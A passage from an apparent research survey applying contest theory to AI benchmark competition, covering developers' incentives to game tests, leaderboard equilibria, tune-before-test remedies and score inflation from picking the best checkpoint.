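Suppose a dollar of test preparation adds *k* times as many points as a dollar of genuine work. If *k* is greater than one, every contestant puts all its money into preparation. The spending formula doesn't change, because each contestant's share of the points still equals its share of the money. Going from two contestants to ten then raises total spending on test preparation from $50 million to $90 million and buys no capability. If *k* is below one, the same $90 million goes into genuine work. Real developers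 would mix the two, since both eventually bring diminishing returns, but the example shows that the number of rivals affects how much they all spend, while the design of the benchmark affects what they spend it on.

### Risk-taking, cheating and sabotage

A contestant can also improve its rank without doing more work of either kind. Hans Hvide (2002) and Hvide with Eirik Kristiansen (2003) studied risk-taking in contests, Matthias Kräkel (2007) and Scott Gilpatric (2011) studied cheating, and Lazear (1989) studied sabotage. The two-contestant model is enough to show when each of these strategies benefits a contestant. Applying the results to teams inside a laboratory is an inference, because the model describes incentives, not what any team has done.

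**Risk-taking.** Lazear and Rosen assume that workers can't choose how much their results vary, and remark that this doesn't matter if workers are indifferent to risk. The remark fits two equal contestants, but a weaker contestant can gain by making its results vary more. Suppose its average result is two points below the leader's, and the difference between their results has a standard deviation of one point. The weaker contestant wins 2% of the time. If it switches to an approach that has the same average result but raises the standard deviation to four points, it wins 31% of the time, so the leader would prefer less variation.

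With many contestants and a single prize, even an average contestant gains from taking risks, because finishing last is no worse than finishing second. If ten equal contestants have normally distributed results, each wins 10% of the time. If one of them doubles its standard deviation without improving its average, it wins about 24% of the time.

Two equal contestants may also want a noisy contest because it lets them work less. If one visibly chooses a riskier approach before either decides how hard to work, the density *f*(0) falls and both work less, while each still has an even chance of winning.

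When a laboratory picks among its teams' variants, a team that is behind has a reason to replace a safe improvement with an untried training method. This can benefit the laboratory, which keeps a success and discards a failure. But a team can also add variation to the score alone, for instance by choosing a small, noisy evaluation, which benefits no one else. In the example above, the increase in risk reduces the better contestant's chance of winning from 98% to 69%. If all the extra variation comes from measurement, the laboratory simply chooses the worse variant more often.

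**Cheating.** Suppose that effort is fixed, that *σ* = 1, and that cheating adds one point. A contestant that cheats against an equal, honest rival wins 76% of the time instead of 50%. Suppose also that an auditor catches each cheater with probability *q* and gives it the loser's prize. A contestant then gains by cheating against an honest rival if (1 − *q*) × 0.76 is greater than 0.5, that is, if *q* is below 34%. If *q* is below about 29%, it gains by cheating whatever the rival does. Both then cheat, and when audits are rare, each still wins about half the time, but with inflated scores.

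A more precise score makes the problem worse. With *σ* = 0.5, the same one-point advantage wins 92% of the time, and the auditor has to catch 46% of cheats to deter the first one. Cheating is also most tempting in close contests. With *σ* = 1, it raises a contestant's chance of winning by 26 percentage points if the two are equal, about six if the contestant is three points behind, and less than two if it is three points ahead. If the penalty is a fixed fine instead of the loss of the prize, a larger prize gap also increases the temptation.

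Inside a laboratory, an audit might be a manager checking whether a team's training data contain the test questions. The calculation suggests that an occasional check may not be enough if losing the comparison is the only penalty. Such a check also does little against the many kinds of gaming that break no rule.

**Sabotage and withheld help.** Under a fixed reward per point, damaging a rival's score earns nothing. In a contest between two, only the difference in scores counts, so taking a point from the rival is worth as much as adding one to one's own score. With a prize gap of 2 and *σ* = 1, help that raises an equal rival's score by one point reduces the helper's chance of winning from 50% to 24%, an expected loss of 0.52. The helper would need another reward to make up for that loss.

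Sabotage helps a contestant most when there are few rivals. Eliminating the only opponent raises an equal contestant's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, but eliminating one of nine raises it only from 10% to 11%. The saboteur also needs access to the rival's work. Sabotage is therefore more of a concern among two or three teams that share code, data and computers than on a public leaderboard. For example, a team that finds an error in a common dataset would have a reason to correct its own copy without telling the others. A laboratory can weaken this motive by reducing the difference in reward between winning and losing teams, or by rewarding the released model's overall result, although a smaller difference also weakens the incentive to work.

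Contest organisers can sometimes use contestants' wish to hurt their rivals to improve scoring. TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve software problems, gives contestants 15 minutes after the programming phase to inspect one another's code. Under the rules described in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011), a contestant can submit a test case that they expect a rival's program to fail. If the program fails, the challenger gains 50 points and the rival loses all points for that problem; if not, the challenger loses 25. A challenge therefore raises the challenger's own expected score when its chance of success exceeds one in three. TopCoder then adds each successful test case to the suite it runs on everyone's programs, which improves the scoring for all contestants. AI developers could challenge one another's benchmark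 results in a similar way, but they would have to reveal far more about their models and training data than they usually do.

### One prize, several prizes or a threshold

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how the organiser of a competition should divide £100 between first and second prize. He proposed a ratio of three to one but did not say what the organiser wanted to achieve. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) answers the question for an organiser who wants the highest total effort. In its model, contestants differ in ability, each knows only its own ability, and the one that exerts the most effort is certain to win.

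Whether the organiser should offer one prize or several depends on how much harder each extra unit of effort is than the last. If each unit is equally hard, or easier than the one before, the organiser should put all the money into a first prize. If each unit is harder than the last, several prizes may be better. A larger first prize mainly motivates the most able contestants, who are most likely to win it. A second prize encourages contestants of middle and low ability but makes the most able try less hard, since they lose less by missing first place. When effort gets harder quickly, the most able have little more to give, and a second prize can gain more effort from the others than it loses from the most able.

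Moldovanu and Sela work through an example with three contestants. When cost is proportional to effort, their formulas give an average effort of 0.45 per contestant with a single prize and 0.39 with two equal prizes. When cost rises with the square of effort, the best division is 63% for first place and 37% for second. Integrating the formulas numerically shows that this division produces only about 4% more average effort than a single prize. They also show that a second prize can remain worthwhile when the organiser can use an entry fee to keep out weak contestants.

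A benchmark designer should not always want more effort. In the table above, the contests with the most effort produce negative net value, because most of the effort goes into gaming. With *k* = 2 and *σ* = 2, the best prize gap is only about 1.4. A second prize that narrows the gap at the top may therefore be useful, even if it reduces total effort.

An organiser can also set an absolute threshold and give the higher payment to everyone who reaches it. According to Lazear and Rosen, trying to beat a standard creates the same kind of incentive as trying to beat another worker, and the right combination of standard and prize gap gives efficient effort. The condition again multiplies the prize gap by a density, which is now the density of the contestant's own luck at the distance between its expected score and the threshold. With *σ* = 1, the density is 0.40 when the threshold equals the expected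 score, compared with 0.28 in a two-person contest, because only one person's luck is involved. If the threshold is two points above the expected score, the density drops to 0.05 and the incentive almost disappears.

A threshold has to be raised as models improve, whereas a ranking adjusts by itself. A threshold is also unfair when a test turns out to be harder than intended, because everyone's score falls but the threshold doesn't. The main advantage of a threshold is that nobody gains by damaging a rival or refusing to help. A laboratory might adopt every data change that improves a score by a set amount instead of choosing one winning team. Teams could then share what they learn without hurting their own chances of reward, though each would still have a reason to game the score it needs to reach.

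### More rivals on TopCoder

When nobody knows the best way to solve a problem, more contestants can try more approaches, and the organiser needs only one to work. The two-contestant model leaves out this benefit. Boudreau and colleagues weighed it against the loss of effort per contestant, using results from TopCoder's elite division between 2001 and 2007.

TopCoder divided several hundred programmers into "rooms" of at most 20, gave every room the same three problems, and ranked the programmers within each room. Room sizes varied mostly because the entrants did not divide evenly into groups of 20 and some who had registered did not show up. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes that worked on the same problem at the same time. They analysed 9,661 combinations of room and problem, covering 645 problems, and controlled for the programmers' previous ratings.

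Each additional contestant lowered a room's average score by 4.6 points, compared with an overall average of 283. The room's highest score fell by 0.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results differed between problems with a standard solution method, which TopCoder's designers assigned to a single field such as geometry, and less predictable problems that combined several fields.

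| Effect of one more contestant | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems in one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems in several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

On problems that spanned several fields, additional attempts improved the best result more than reduced effort worsened it, but this was not true of the average result. The evidence for this net improvement is modest. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the +2.2 is the sum of two estimates, each with considerable uncertainty, and Boudreau and colleagues report no separate test of whether that sum is above zero.

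The decline in average scores fits the Tullock formula, in which going from 15 to 20 contestants reduces individual effort by about a quarter. On TopCoder, five more contestants would lower the average score by about 8%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because scores do not measure effort; Boudreau and colleagues infer the change in effort from them. The effect of adding contestants was about as large in contests without cash prizes, where programmers competed for ratings and reputation, as it was overall. This result is relevant to public AI leaderboards because they, too, directly offer mostly reputation.

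Strong contestants may react differently from average ones when a contest grows. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theoretical claim that everyone reduces effort. Some highly expert contestants may work harder, because the best rival in a larger field tends to be stronger and they must do more to win. The TopCoder data show no sign of this among high scores, which fell the most. The 90th percentile fell by 9.4 points for each added contestant, and the 25th by 1.7. Boudreau and colleagues caution that the scoring scale may partly explain the difference, since scores near zero have little room to fall.

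TopCoder is good evidence that an open contest can produce unusual solutions, but weaker evidence about contests on a fixed benchmark. Its programmers saw each problem for the first time during the contest and had 75 minutes to solve it, so they could not prepare for the particular questions. Nearly all the rooms also had between 15 and 20 contestants, so the results don't show what happens when a contest grows from two or three teams to ten.

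### Creative and mechanistic effort

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, bring contest theory and the multitask problem together to model what they call benchmark hacking in machine-learning competitions. A contestant divides its work between *creative* effort *a*, such as designing a new algorithm, and *mechanistic* effort *m*, such as trying large numbers of standard settings. Its average score is

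**μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(m, γ)**

Expertise *θ* makes creative effort more productive, and better AI tools *γ* make mechanistic effort more productive for everyone. Both kinds of effort have diminishing returns. The contestant's payoff is its prize plus its score, minus an amount that depends on its total effort. The score has some value to the contestant regardless of rank. The organiser wants creative effort but sees only the score.

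Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant with the same person working alone for the value of the score. They define *performance manipulation* as a contest increasing mechanistic effort without increasing creative effort. In equilibrium, this happens with the least expert contestants but not the most expert. Someone with little expertise gains more points from more tuning than from trying a new idea, so they respond to a prize by tuning more. Experts respond with more creative work, although a strong enough contest can lead even them to do some tuning as their ideas begin to run out.

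AI tools change how much a score reveals about expertise. When the tools are weak, experts can reach a high score with less effort than others, so the ranking reflects expertise. When the tools are strong enough, everyone relies on mechanistic effort alone and needs the same amount of it to reach a given score, so the ranking no longer reflects expertise. Scores lose information here because everyone can do the mechanistic work equally well, whereas in Frankel and Kartik they lose it because people differ in their ability to game.

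Surprisingly, Qiu and colleagues find that larger prize gaps between successive ranks reduce the number of contestants who manipulate, whereas the multitask examples called for weaker incentives. The difference comes from diminishing returns to mechanistic effort, such as tuning. Suppose that after *m* units of tuning, the next unit adds 4/(1 + *m*) points, while a unit of creative effort always adds about one. A contestant tunes until *m* = 3, when creative work becomes equally productive. If a small prize motivates two units of effort, both go to tuning. If a larger prize motivates five, three go to tuning and two to creative work.

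The contestant in this example no longer counts as manipulating, but it does more tuning than before. A steeper prize can therefore reduce the number of manipulators while increasing total mechanistic effort. Steeper prizes are a sensible remedy if contestants soon exhaust the easy gains from tuning, but not if each additional unit of gaming keeps adding points, as in the earlier worked example.

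Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the model on 28 contests from 2010 to 2021 on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. They used a language model to identify the techniques in about 1,350 published scripts and classify each technique as creative or mechanistic. The average script contained 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Contestants whom Kaggle rated as expert coders used 0.4 more creative techniques than others in the same contest and about the same number of mechanistic ones. Across a much larger set of results, experts scored 3.6 percentage points higher on a standard measure of predictive accuracy.

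These patterns fit the assumption that expertise matters more for creative work, but they aren't a test of the predictions about manipulation. Testing those would require comparing people in a contest with similar people working alone, and testing the prize result would require contests with different prize structures. The labels are also uncertain, since a stronger language model gave the same label to only 63% of the techniques that the first had called creative. Only about 3% of contest entries had published code, and Kaggle's expert rating depends on how popular a person's shared code is.

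Mechanistic effort is not always gaming, either. Kaggle bases its final ranking on test data that contestants get no feedback on during the contest. If routine tuning raises a score there, the improvement has carried over to new examples of the same task, so it counts as a gain in underlying capability.

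## A model of developers competing on a leaderboard

The designer of an AI leaderboard can change the testing procedure but not the value of a high rank. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) ask whether a better procedure can still stop developers from preparing specially for the test. They find that an ordinary leaderboard may give developers no stable point at which to stop preparing, and that a designer can remove the incentive to prepare this way by giving every model the same task-specific training before scoring it.

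### The rules of the game

The designer moves first. It chooses a benchmark and an amount of training, Δ, that it will give every submitted model. On an ordinary leaderboard, Δ is zero. The developers see this choice, and each then decides how much benchmark-specific training *e* to add on its own, without knowing what the others will do. A model with capability *θ* scores *v*(*θ*, Δ + *e*), and the leaderboard ranks the models by score. A developer whose model finishes in place *r* has a payoff of

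**Rᵣ − c(e)**

where *R*ᵣ is the reward for that place and *c*(*e*) is the cost of the training it added.

Capability is fixed, so this training raises a score without improving the model. All of it is gaming, whereas contestants in earlier contest models could also do genuine work. The developers know how capable each model is, but the designer doesn't. The designer wants a ranking that matches capability exactly, with as little common training as possible.

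Chen and colleagues assume that each further step of training costs a developer at least as much as the last. They also make three assumptions about scores:

- When two models have had the same preparation, the more capable one scores higher.
- Training has diminishing returns, and each model's score eventually levels off.
- A weaker model needs more steps than a stronger one to reach a given score, and the difference never shrinks as the target rises. If it needs 50 more steps to reach 80%, it needs at least 50 more to reach 85%.

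### When developers are content to do nothing

In any pure-strategy equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing its own amount of training, a more capable model scores at least as high as a less capable one. Suppose that B outscored the more capable A. B's lead must be worth the cost of the extra training, or B would train less and drop back to A's score. By the third assumption, A could reach B's score with no more extra steps than B would save by dropping back. Those steps would cost A no more than they cost B, because A has done less training so far. A would also gain at least as much reward by moving up as B would lose by moving down. So if B's lead is worth its cost, A should train more to match B's score, and the outcome can't be an equilibrium.

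Therefore, no developer adds any training in a pure-strategy equilibrium. The least capable model finishes last, and its developer would get the last-place reward without adding training, so it adds none. The next model up then stays ahead without added training, so its developer adds none either, and the same reasoning applies to each model up to the top. This assumes that ties go to the more capable model.

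The remaining question is when this outcome is stable. Let *e*ᵣ(Δ) be the number of extra steps that the model in place *r* needs to overtake the one directly above it, if no developer has added any training. Doing nothing is an equilibrium exactly when, for every place below the first,

**c(eᵣ(Δ)) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ**

If overtaking costs less than the reward gap at even one place, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. A developer could also jump several places at once, but under these assumptions a long jump costs at least as much as the separate overtakes combined, so checking each pair of neighbours is enough.

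### Three developers and rewards of 10, 4 and 0

Suppose that developers A, B and C, in order of their models' capability, compete for rewards of 10, 4 and 0, and that each training step costs 0.01. First place is worth 6 more than second, so B would pay for up to 600 steps to reach it. C would pay for up to 400 steps to reach second place. Suppose also that a step adds the same number of points to every model, at least over this range, and that each model leads the next by the points gained in 100 steps. Overtaking the model above then costs about 1, which is far below either reward gap, so no pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

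The table follows A and B while C does nothing.

| Steps by A | Steps by B | A's payoff | B's payoff | Who would change, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | B trains for 101 steps and takes first place |
| 0 | 101 | 4 | 8.99 | A trains for 1 step and takes it back |
| 1 | 101 | 9.99 | 2.99 | B trains for 102 steps, and so on upwards |
| 500 | 0 | 5 | 4 | A stops training, because B has given up |

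B gives up once A reaches 500 steps, since winning would take 601 steps and cost more than 6. But if B gives up, A has no reason to train, and B can then win with 101 steps again. The developers choose at the same time, so the table shows their reasoning, not a predicted sequence of events.

Flatter rewards would weaken this competition. If the same total of 14 were split into 5, 4.7 and 4.3, moving up a place would be worth at most 40 steps, and no developer would take 100. Chen and colleagues write in one passage that the urge to overtake persists when rewards are "sufficiently flat", and in another that small reward gaps can rule out an equilibrium. Their theorem and the discussion after it imply the opposite, that incentives weaken as rewards fall more smoothly from place to place. The pressure to overtake comes from large differences in reward between models with similar scores. It falls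 on developers near first place in a winner-take-all contest, and on those around tenth place if the top ten share the reward equally.

Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst on benchmarks where scores are bunched together. This happens on old benchmarks that nearly every leading model has mastered, and on new ones where all models still do badly.

### Equilibria with unpredictable effort

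Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that no Nash equilibrium exists on current benchmarks, but their proof covers only pure strategies. Developers can also randomise, or at least act in ways their rivals can't predict. If they train for a whole number of steps and never spend more than the rewards are worth, each has a finite number of options. Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in which at least one developer randomises.

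Such an equilibrium is easy to calculate for A and B alone, competing for 10 and 4. A trains for between 0 and 500 steps. B doesn't train at all one time in six and otherwise trains for between 100 and 600 steps. A's choices are spread so that B wins with probability *y*/600 if it trains for *y* steps. B's expected gain from training is therefore 6 × *y*/600, or 0.01*y*, which equals the cost, so B has no reason to prefer one amount to another.

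On average, A trains for 208 steps and B for 292. B's average payoff is 4, the same as if it had never trained, while A's falls from 10 to 5. Any pure-strategy equilibrium ranks the models correctly, but this example has none, and A finishes first only 51% of the time even though its model is stronger.

### Tune-before-test

Chen and colleagues' remedy is *tune-before-test*, which Zhang and colleagues proposed under the name train-before-test. The designer fine-tunes every submitted model on the same task-specific data before scoring it. This gives unprepared models a chance to catch up with prepared ones. It also uses up the easy gains, so a developer has to train for longer to move its model up a place. Chen and colleagues prove that the effort needed to overtake another model never falls as Δ rises. Once there is enough common training to make doing nothing an equilibrium, it remains an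 equilibrium with more.

They tested the assumptions on Winogrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions about what a pronoun refers to. They trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on its training questions and measured their accuracy on separate ones. Within this one model family, they used size as a stand-in for capability. They then fitted a curve of the form

**logit(s) = α + β log(1 + e)**

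to each model's results. Here *s* is the score, rescaled to run from 0 at the model's lower limit to 1 at its upper limit, and logit(*s*) is the logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*). The constant *α* describes the model's starting point, and *β* how quickly it responds to training.

Chen and colleagues used the curves to calculate the smallest number of extra steps, of eight examples each, that would change the ranking. Without common training, 18 steps were enough, compared with 384,668 after 3,000 common steps. At the prices in the example above, overtaking would cost 0.18 without common training and about 3,847 with it, while the largest reward gap is only 6. Even after only 500 common steps, the 14-billion-parameter model scores 91.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model would need another 5,890 steps to match it.

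By their estimate, even a tiny amount of common training can be enough. For the pair of models that is hardest to stabilise, they start from a catch-up effort of 13.7 steps and suppose that moving up is worth 1,000 steps to the weaker model's developer. The common training needed is then roughly

**(1,000/13.7)^0.33 ≈ 4 steps**

The exponent is the weaker model's *β* divided by the stronger model's. It is low here because the stronger model learns about three times as fast, so common training soon widens its lead. Four steps use only 32 examples. The result is a rough guide at best, because the formula omits a constant factor and the result depends on how the fitted curves behave at the very start of training.

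### Whether common training improves rankings

Zhang and colleagues had already tested the method on a much larger scale, with 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set for five passes through the data, at three learning rates. They then chose the best checkpoint using a separate validation set and scored it on the test set.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two benchmarks' rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without common training, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. With common training, tau rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It also improved between benchmarks that test the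 same kind of skill, where disagreement is hardest to explain by real differences between models. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

After common training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks. That fits the idea that many of the earlier disagreements came from unequal preparation. It is less clear that this factor is broad capability. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of the agreement may reflect the advantage of large models over small ones. The experiment included no leading commercial models, which differ much less.

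Ranking models after giving them all the same extra training measures what Zhang and colleagues call their potential, which an ordinary ranking does not. Potential matters to a firm that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work. Someone who will use the model as it comes may care more about its score without the extra training, and they recommend keeping direct evaluation for that purpose.

### Weak points in the argument

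The 384,668 steps come from the fitted curves, not from training runs of that length. The formula uses the logarithm of the number of steps, so a small error in the predicted score becomes a very large error in the steps needed to reach it. The calculation is good evidence that overtaking becomes much harder, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many steps overtaking would take.

Using size as a measure of capability probably makes the ranking look more stable than it would be among close rivals. One Qwen2.5 model in the experiment is twice as large as the next, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competing models from different developers are likely to be closer in capability. On HellaSwag, one of eight other benchmarks they tried, extra training never let a smaller model catch up with a larger one, so developers would have had no reason to game the test. Chen and colleagues also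 had to assume that Qwen2.5 models of all sizes had received about the same preparation before the experiment.

The game ranks developers without noise, so the smallest lead always wins. If luck affects the ranking enough, developers can settle on a positive amount of effort, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament. The result that developers either do nothing or never settle therefore depends on precise rankings. Real developers also submit repeatedly and don't know exactly how capable their rivals' models are.

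More seriously, the model adds the designer's training to the developer's as if every training step were equally effective. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. A developer with better data than the designer's might therefore keep an advantage after common training. It could also prepare its model to benefit unusually well from the kind of tuning the designer uses.

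Suitable training data may not exist either. Zhang and colleagues could use only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and many newer ones provide only a test. Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one solved example. They first use reinforcement learning on that example to teach the model the task's format. The model then answers each benchmark question several times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one, so this stage needs no answer key. On MATH500, changing the starting example altered the result by less than 1%.

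This method trains models on the benchmark's own questions, so their scores might not reflect how well they would do on new questions. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the MATH500 questions and tested them on the other half. The models scored almost equally well on both halves. However, the method rewards a model for repeating its most common answer even when that answer is wrong, so the model needs some initial competence for the method to work.

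Either kind of tuning requires permission to change the model. An outside designer can download an openly available model and train it, but needs the developer's cooperation to train one whose parameters are secret. Tuning is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues' study required 1,464 fine-tuned models, and these were relatively small, with at most 14 billion parameters each. In Chen and colleagues' game, the designer values a correct ranking so highly that it will always pay for enough training, but a small academic group running a leaderboard may not be able to afford it.

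### Competing on several skills

Chen and colleagues treat capability as a single fixed quantity. In Raman and colleagues' model, developers choose how much to invest in each of several skills, and the investment makes their models genuinely better. The question is then whether competition leads developers to build similar models. Developer *i*'s payoff, if it has one rival *j*, is

**Σₖ wₖσ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(xᵢ)**

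*θ*ᵢₖ is the ability of developer *i*'s model at skill *k*, *w*ₖ is that skill's weight in the evaluation, and *x*ᵢ is the developer's total investment. The function *σ* turns a difference in ability into a probability of winning a comparison. With more rivals, the developer's win rate is the average of this probability over all of them.

Because a small lead now wins only slightly more than half of all comparisons, a pure-strategy equilibrium is easier to reach. Raman and colleagues prove that one exists if returns to investment diminish quickly enough relative to the curvature of *σ*. For example, if *σ* is the logistic curve and ability is *a* log(1 + *x*), *a* ≤ 1 is sufficient.

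Without diminishing returns, the equilibrium can disappear. Raman and colleagues consider two developers whose ability equals their investment. Each unit of investment costs *α*, and a lead of *z* wins with probability *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*τz*)). A larger *τ* makes small leads more decisive, and in the extreme case of a leaderboard without noise, any lead always wins. When *τ* exceeds 4*α*, developers with equal investments would both gain by adding a little. If one is ahead, the other either invests nothing or does better by overtaking it, so no pair of choices is stable. If a unit costs a tenth of the value of a guaranteed win, the equilibrium disappears once a one-unit lead wins more than about 60% of comparisons.

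### Converging or specialising

Raman and colleagues show that developers with the same strengths can reach an equilibrium in which they build the same model, while different strengths can lead them to specialise. Their example has two developers and two equally weighted skills, such as coding and writing. Investing *x* in a skill gives developer 1 an ability of log(1 + *x*) in coding or ¼ log(1 + *x*) in writing, and these are reversed for developer 2. Each unit of investment reduces a developer's payoff by 1/18 of the value of a guaranteed win.

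In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its strong skill and nothing in the other. Developer 1 then wins two-thirds of coding comparisons and one-third of writing comparisons, and the slope of *σ* is 2/9 for both skills. A little more investment in coding would raise Developer 1's overall win rate at a rate of ½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18 per unit, which just covers the cost. Investment in writing would raise it at a rate of only ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36, so it isn't worthwhile. Both developers still win half of all comparisons, as they would without investing, but users get a better coding model and a better writing model.

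If both developers had developer 1's strengths, the same formulas would give an equilibrium where each invests 1.25 units in coding and nothing in writing. The models would be identical, and neither would improve at writing, even though writing counts for half the score.

Developers with different strengths can still produce similar models. In another of Raman and colleagues' examples, the evaluator gives one skill 65% of the weight, and each developer can improve that skill cheaply through a different kind of investment. The developers spend their money on different things but end up with models whose relative strengths are almost identical, so the evaluator's weights can make models more alike.

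Donahue and Raghavan reached a less favourable view of win rates, because a developer gains most from improving where its model is close to its rivals. In the coding and writing example, developer 1 is as far ahead in one skill as it is behind in the other, so this effect favours neither skill, and developer 1 works on coding because it can improve at that more easily. Whether developers specialise in practice depends on how large and lasting such differences in difficulty are.

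### Evidence from LM Arena and OpenRouter

Raman and colleagues looked for these patterns in LM Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. To see where each developer was unusually strong or weak, they took its highest-rated model and removed the effects of the model's overall strength and of each category's average rating.

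Developers as a whole showed little sign of building models with the same strengths. The similarity between their profiles was almost the same as when the results were shuffled at random. However, Google's and Meta's models were both relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were both relatively strong in following instructions. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, a relative strength or weakness lasted through every quarter. Overall specialisation rose and then fell.

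Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Across 106 changes in developers' top models, each additional ten points behind the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Some of this could be an illusion, because a model whose rating is low by chance will seem to lag, and its successor will then seem to catch up. Raman and colleagues measured this effect by splitting a sample of raw votes in half and found it equivalent to about one point, too small to explain the result. They also estimated each developer's usual rate of improvement in each category from only about nine changes on average. Series this short tend to exaggerate catch-up, so the true figure may be lower than 4.8.

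The leading models moved closer together over the same period. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

Usage also became less concentrated. Raman and colleagues studied traffic on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many developers' models. They calculated how many equally popular developers would produce the same concentration of traffic as the actual market. From January 2025 to August 2026, this number grew to 2.7 times its starting value. Customers may have been choosing different models for different tasks, but OpenRouter handles only some AI use and sometimes selects the model automatically.

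As Raman and colleagues acknowledge, none of these trends shows that leaderboards caused developers to converge or specialise. But the narrowing gaps matter for Chen and colleagues' argument. If gaps are also narrowing on fixed benchmarks, overtaking a rival takes less test preparation than it used to, so developers have more reason to prepare for the test unless the rewards for rank have shrunk as well.

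## Choosing the best of many checkpoints and submissions

When rivals' scores are close, a developer can move up a place in the ranking without preparing for the test, by scoring many checkpoints or variants and publishing only the best result. The chosen candidate is usually better than the average one, but its published score has usually also benefited more from chance.

### How picking a winner inflates its score

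A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have contained. If a model would answer a share *p* of all those questions correctly, its score on *n* independent questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 80% and the benchmark has 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points.

When two variants of one model answer the same questions, their scores differ only because of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up 10% of the 500, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. Independent noise of 1 point in each variant's score would produce the same standard error.

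Suppose that *N* candidates are equally good and that each score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*. The expected gap between the best score and the average score is then *mσ*, where *m* depends only on *N*.

| Candidates *N* | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple *m* | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The first few attempts add the most. Ten candidates already produce about three-quarters of the inflation that 27 do.

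Real candidates also differ in capability. Suppose a developer has 27 variants whose true capability varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1 point. Variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points, and the winner scores on average 2.00 × 1.41 = 2.8 points above the mean. As in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, the two variances are equal, so on average 1.4 points of that lead reflect higher capability and the other 1.4 are luck.

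Choosing the highest-scoring model still makes sense for the developer, which ends up with a better model than if it had picked at random. But it makes comparisons with rivals less reliable. Suppose a rival has a single model that is 2 points better than the first developer's average. That model would score 2 points above the average and lose to the chosen model, which scored 2.8 above it, even though the rival's model is better by 0.6 points.

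Inflation accounts for more of the winner's lead when the candidates are nearly alike. If the true spread is only half a point and the noise is still 1 point, the winner scores 2.2 points above average, but only a fifth of that lead is real. A developer that makes many small adjustments late in training and keeps the best is in roughly this position.

### Noise between checkpoints and training runs

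One point of noise is a modest assumption for language models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured at the Allen Institute for AI how much scores vary during training. Over the final 30 checkpoints for one-billion-parameter models, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points, so the best of the 30 would score almost a point above their average.

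Retraining a model gives a different result because its starting values and the order of its data depend on a random number, called a *seed*. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models that differed only in starting values or only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between seeds. This checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation between benchmarks in noise from starting values, and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. A developer can therefore roughly estimate a benchmark's noise from a single training run.

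Noise between training runs can be larger than the sampling error that evaluators usually quote. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and scored the results on the same 1,000 questions. The scores varied about twice as much as expected from the test's sampling error of ±3.4 points. Before that check, the project had reported differences between recipes that were too small for such a test to establish. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI coding agents trained small language models, most standard deviations across three seeds were between one and three points, but the largest, on coding, was 6.9.

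*ParetoRSI-Gym* also gives some evidence that selection finds better models. In runs by the agent Claude Code, the checkpoint with the best score on a proxy measure beat the final checkpoint on a separate set of benchmarks in all five subjects, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. Differences of this size are not conclusive with only three seeds, but their direction is consistent with the example above, in which part of a winner's lead is real.

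*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) found far less noise, with a standard deviation below half a point on every task it checked. However, it ran one finished model three times, always taking the model's most probable output. This tests whether the scoring is repeatable, but it doesn't measure differences between training runs or luck in the choice of questions, which *VANTAGE-Bench* describes as the larger source of uncertainty.

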